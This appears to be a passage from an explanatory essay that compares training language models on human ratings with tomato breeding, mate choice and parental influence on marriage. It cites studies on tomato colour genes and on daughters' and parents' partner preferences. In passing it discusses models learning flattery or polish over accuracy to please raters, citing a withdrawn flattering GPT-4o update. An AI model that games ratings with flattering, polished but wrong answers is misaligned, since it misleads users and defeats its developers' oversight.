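That experiment also shows that a tomato can be both evenly coloured and sweet. The added gene was active throughout the fruit, so the unripe tomatoes were evenly dark green, and they ripened at the normal time, though pale unripe fruit may still make ripeness easier to judge. Breeders lost sugar because the evenly coloured plants available to them happened to carry a broken gene. In the formula for correlated traits, the covariance between evenness and sugar was negative among those available plants, but it need not be negative among all possible plants. Similarly, the more polished of a model's current answers can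 be less accurate, even if another model could write answers that are both polished and accurate.

The harm from this gene was limited, because once every plant in a variety has two broken copies, further selection for pale fruit can't lower sugar any more through it. *Solanum lycopersicum GOLDEN 2-LIKE 2 transcription factor affects fruit quality* reports that most cultivated varieties now have the mutation. Shoppers who pick tomatoes by colour eat the blander fruit themselves, much as users who vote for polished answers may later rely on them. But the shopper tastes the tomato within days, while a user who believes a polished answer that 1900 was a leap year may never learn that it's wrong.

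### When parents help to choose

In breeding, only the breeder has a plan, but training on ratings involves both a developer and raters. In many societies, marriage also has two evaluators, because parents influence whom their children marry. Parents and children usually both want the marriage to succeed, but they weigh looks differently.

Fugère, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Relative Importance of Attractiveness and Intelligence to the Mate Preferences*, tested this with 201 young women and 187 of their parents, nearly all mothers. Each participant saw photographs of two men, whose looks other women had rated at 5.33 and 2.63 out of 7. The researchers also gave each man an invented intelligence rating, supposedly from his peers, using the same two numbers. The better-looking man had the higher intelligence rating for some families and the lower one for others. The young women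 chose the better long-term partner for themselves, and the parents chose for their daughters.

| | Daughters | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated importance of intelligence, out of 7 | 5.31 | 5.22 |
| Stated importance of attractiveness, out of 7 | 4.75 | 4.23 |
| Chose the better-looking man | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Weight of attractiveness in judging a man's desirability | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Weight of the intelligence information | 0.22 | 0.41 |

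Daughters and parents both said that intelligence mattered more than looks, but in practice both gave more weight to looks. Daughters weighted attractiveness about 3.5 times as heavily as intelligence, compared with 1.4 times for parents. Participants also judged the same intelligence ratings slightly more favourably when they belonged to the better-looking man. Raters in PRISM may have made a similar mistake when they perceived longer answers as more factual.

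Daughters and parents chose the same man in 73.8% of 183 pairs. They would have agreed about 54% of the time if their choices had been unrelated, so the actual rate was only about 20 percentage points above chance. In 36 of the 48 disagreements, the daughter chose the better-looking man and the parent chose the other.

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that participants could see a man's face but had to take his intelligence from a number supplied by strangers. They may have given the face more weight because they could judge it themselves, without caring more about looks in general. The study also used only two photographs, and the choice had no real consequences for participants. Still, earlier experiments that Fugère and colleagues review had similar results. In one, people had a limited number of points to spend on a partner's qualities. When points were scarce, daughters spent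 more than mothers on good looks and less on ambition and hard work.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* discusses one explanation for why women and their parents prefer different men, which goes back to the biologist Robert Trivers. A woman shares half her genes with her own children and a quarter with her sister's, while her parents share a quarter with every grandchild. Suppose a handsome husband would benefit her own children by 3 units, while a rich one would benefit them by 2 and her sister's children by 1.5. Weighted by shared genes, the handsome man is worth 1.5 to her and the rich man 1.375, so she prefers the handsome man. Her parents prefer the rich man, who is worth 0.875 to them, compared with 0.75 for the handsome one.

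If she had no siblings, everyone in this example would prefer the handsome man. Astral Codex Ten objects that only children seem to have the same arguments with their parents, though it gives no data. It suggests instead that people choose their own partners with old, specialised instincts, while parents have to reason about the match and so rely on things they can easily understand, such as salary. This is also a conjecture. Comparing one-child families with larger ones would be a good test of the first explanation.

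Developers resemble the parents in this second account. They aren't present when a user reacts to an answer, so they rely on benchmark scores and other numbers they can compare. Choosing this way doesn't guarantee better judgement. Fugère and colleagues cite research in which women who chose their own husbands had more children than women in arranged marriages, although the two groups probably also differed in other ways.

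The comparison fails because parents usually have their own opinion of the suitor, whereas a developer employs raters because it can't judge every answer itself. A paid rater also doesn't have to live with the choice, as a daughter does. A developer may side with users even when its own testers have doubts, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

### The comparisons side by side

| | Mate choice | Breeding for looks | Marriage with parental influence | Training on ratings |
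|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The animal or person choosing | Breeders, guided by buyers | The couple and their parents | Raters, through a process the developer designs |
| Do they have a goal? | People may; peahens need not | Yes, such as a look, sales or an easy harvest | Yes, usually a good marriage | Yes, useful answers and a popular product |
| Who bears the cost of a bad choice? | The chooser and any offspring | Mostly the dog, or whoever eats the tomato | Mostly the couple | Mostly users, and sometimes the developer |
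| Is taste inherited with the trait? | It can be | No, people pass it on separately | Perhaps partly, through genes and upbringing | Not with a fixed reward model; possibly with related AI judges |
| How fast does feedback come? | Over a lifetime or generations | After at least one generation | Over years | Ratings in minutes, consequences much later or never |
| Can the rule be changed? | Slowly, by selection or learning | Yes, if breeders and buyers agree | Yes, by persuasion | Yes, by changing the instructions, raters or reward |

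Breeding matches training on ratings best on the second and last rows. It also lacks an inherited link between the taste and the trait, since a flat-faced dog doesn't pass a liking for flat faces to the people who buy its puppies. Buyers can still grow fonder of flat faces by seeing more of them, as raters might get used to polish. Mate choice remains the better comparison for AI judges related to the model they score. Parental influence is the only one of the three that clearly separates the person who takes the longer view from the person who reacts to the look.

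### One model instead of a population

None of the three involves the kind of change that happens in a neural network. In a population, some individuals reproduce more than others and the mixture changes, but selection doesn't alter the individuals. A moth doesn't get paler because Sotala likes pale moths. In AI training, a computer calculates a gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, would raise or lower the reward. It then changes all the weights slightly, and training continues with the same model.

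A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or a lucky combination of genes, while gradient training uses each example to calculate which changes would help. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* presents this as a reason for optimism, since developers should be able to remove bad habits more efficiently. But training also reinforces whatever raters happen to reward just as efficiently, including bold headings if they raise the score.

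The Price equation treats a model's outputs as if they were a population, and it describes well how their probabilities change in a single step of training. Lengthening one widowbird's tail does not affect other birds' tails, but a model's outputs all come from the same weights. A change that makes headings more common in answers about calendars can therefore also make them more common in answers about tax, even if no rater has ever compared two answers about tax.

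A language model can also represent ideas that a genome can't. Unlike a dog, which is born with no concept of what breeders want, a model that has read enough text can describe what its developers and raters are likely to want. According to the forum post, this is another advantage over breeding, although a model may understand a goal without pursuing it. The same ability could let a model learn to distinguish what impresses raters from what is true.

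A mistake is usually easier to undo in a model than in a breed. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the earlier version. Tomato breeders can recover the working gene only because some cultivated varieties and wild relatives still carry it, and crossing it back in takes several generations. But a developer may give one model to hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas a breed with bad lungs or a narrow airway exists beside many healthier breeds.

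In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope considers evolution a bad analogy for how AI systems gain abilities and contrasts it with the learning an animal does within its lifetime. Such learning is closer to gradient training because the same brain changes with experience. The forum post objects that people can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, whereas breeders and developers do choose what to reward. Training a dog with treats combines the two, since the trainer decides what earns a treat and the same dog changes. But a dog trainer can see whether the dog sat, while the developer has only a reward model's estimate of whether people would have liked the answer.
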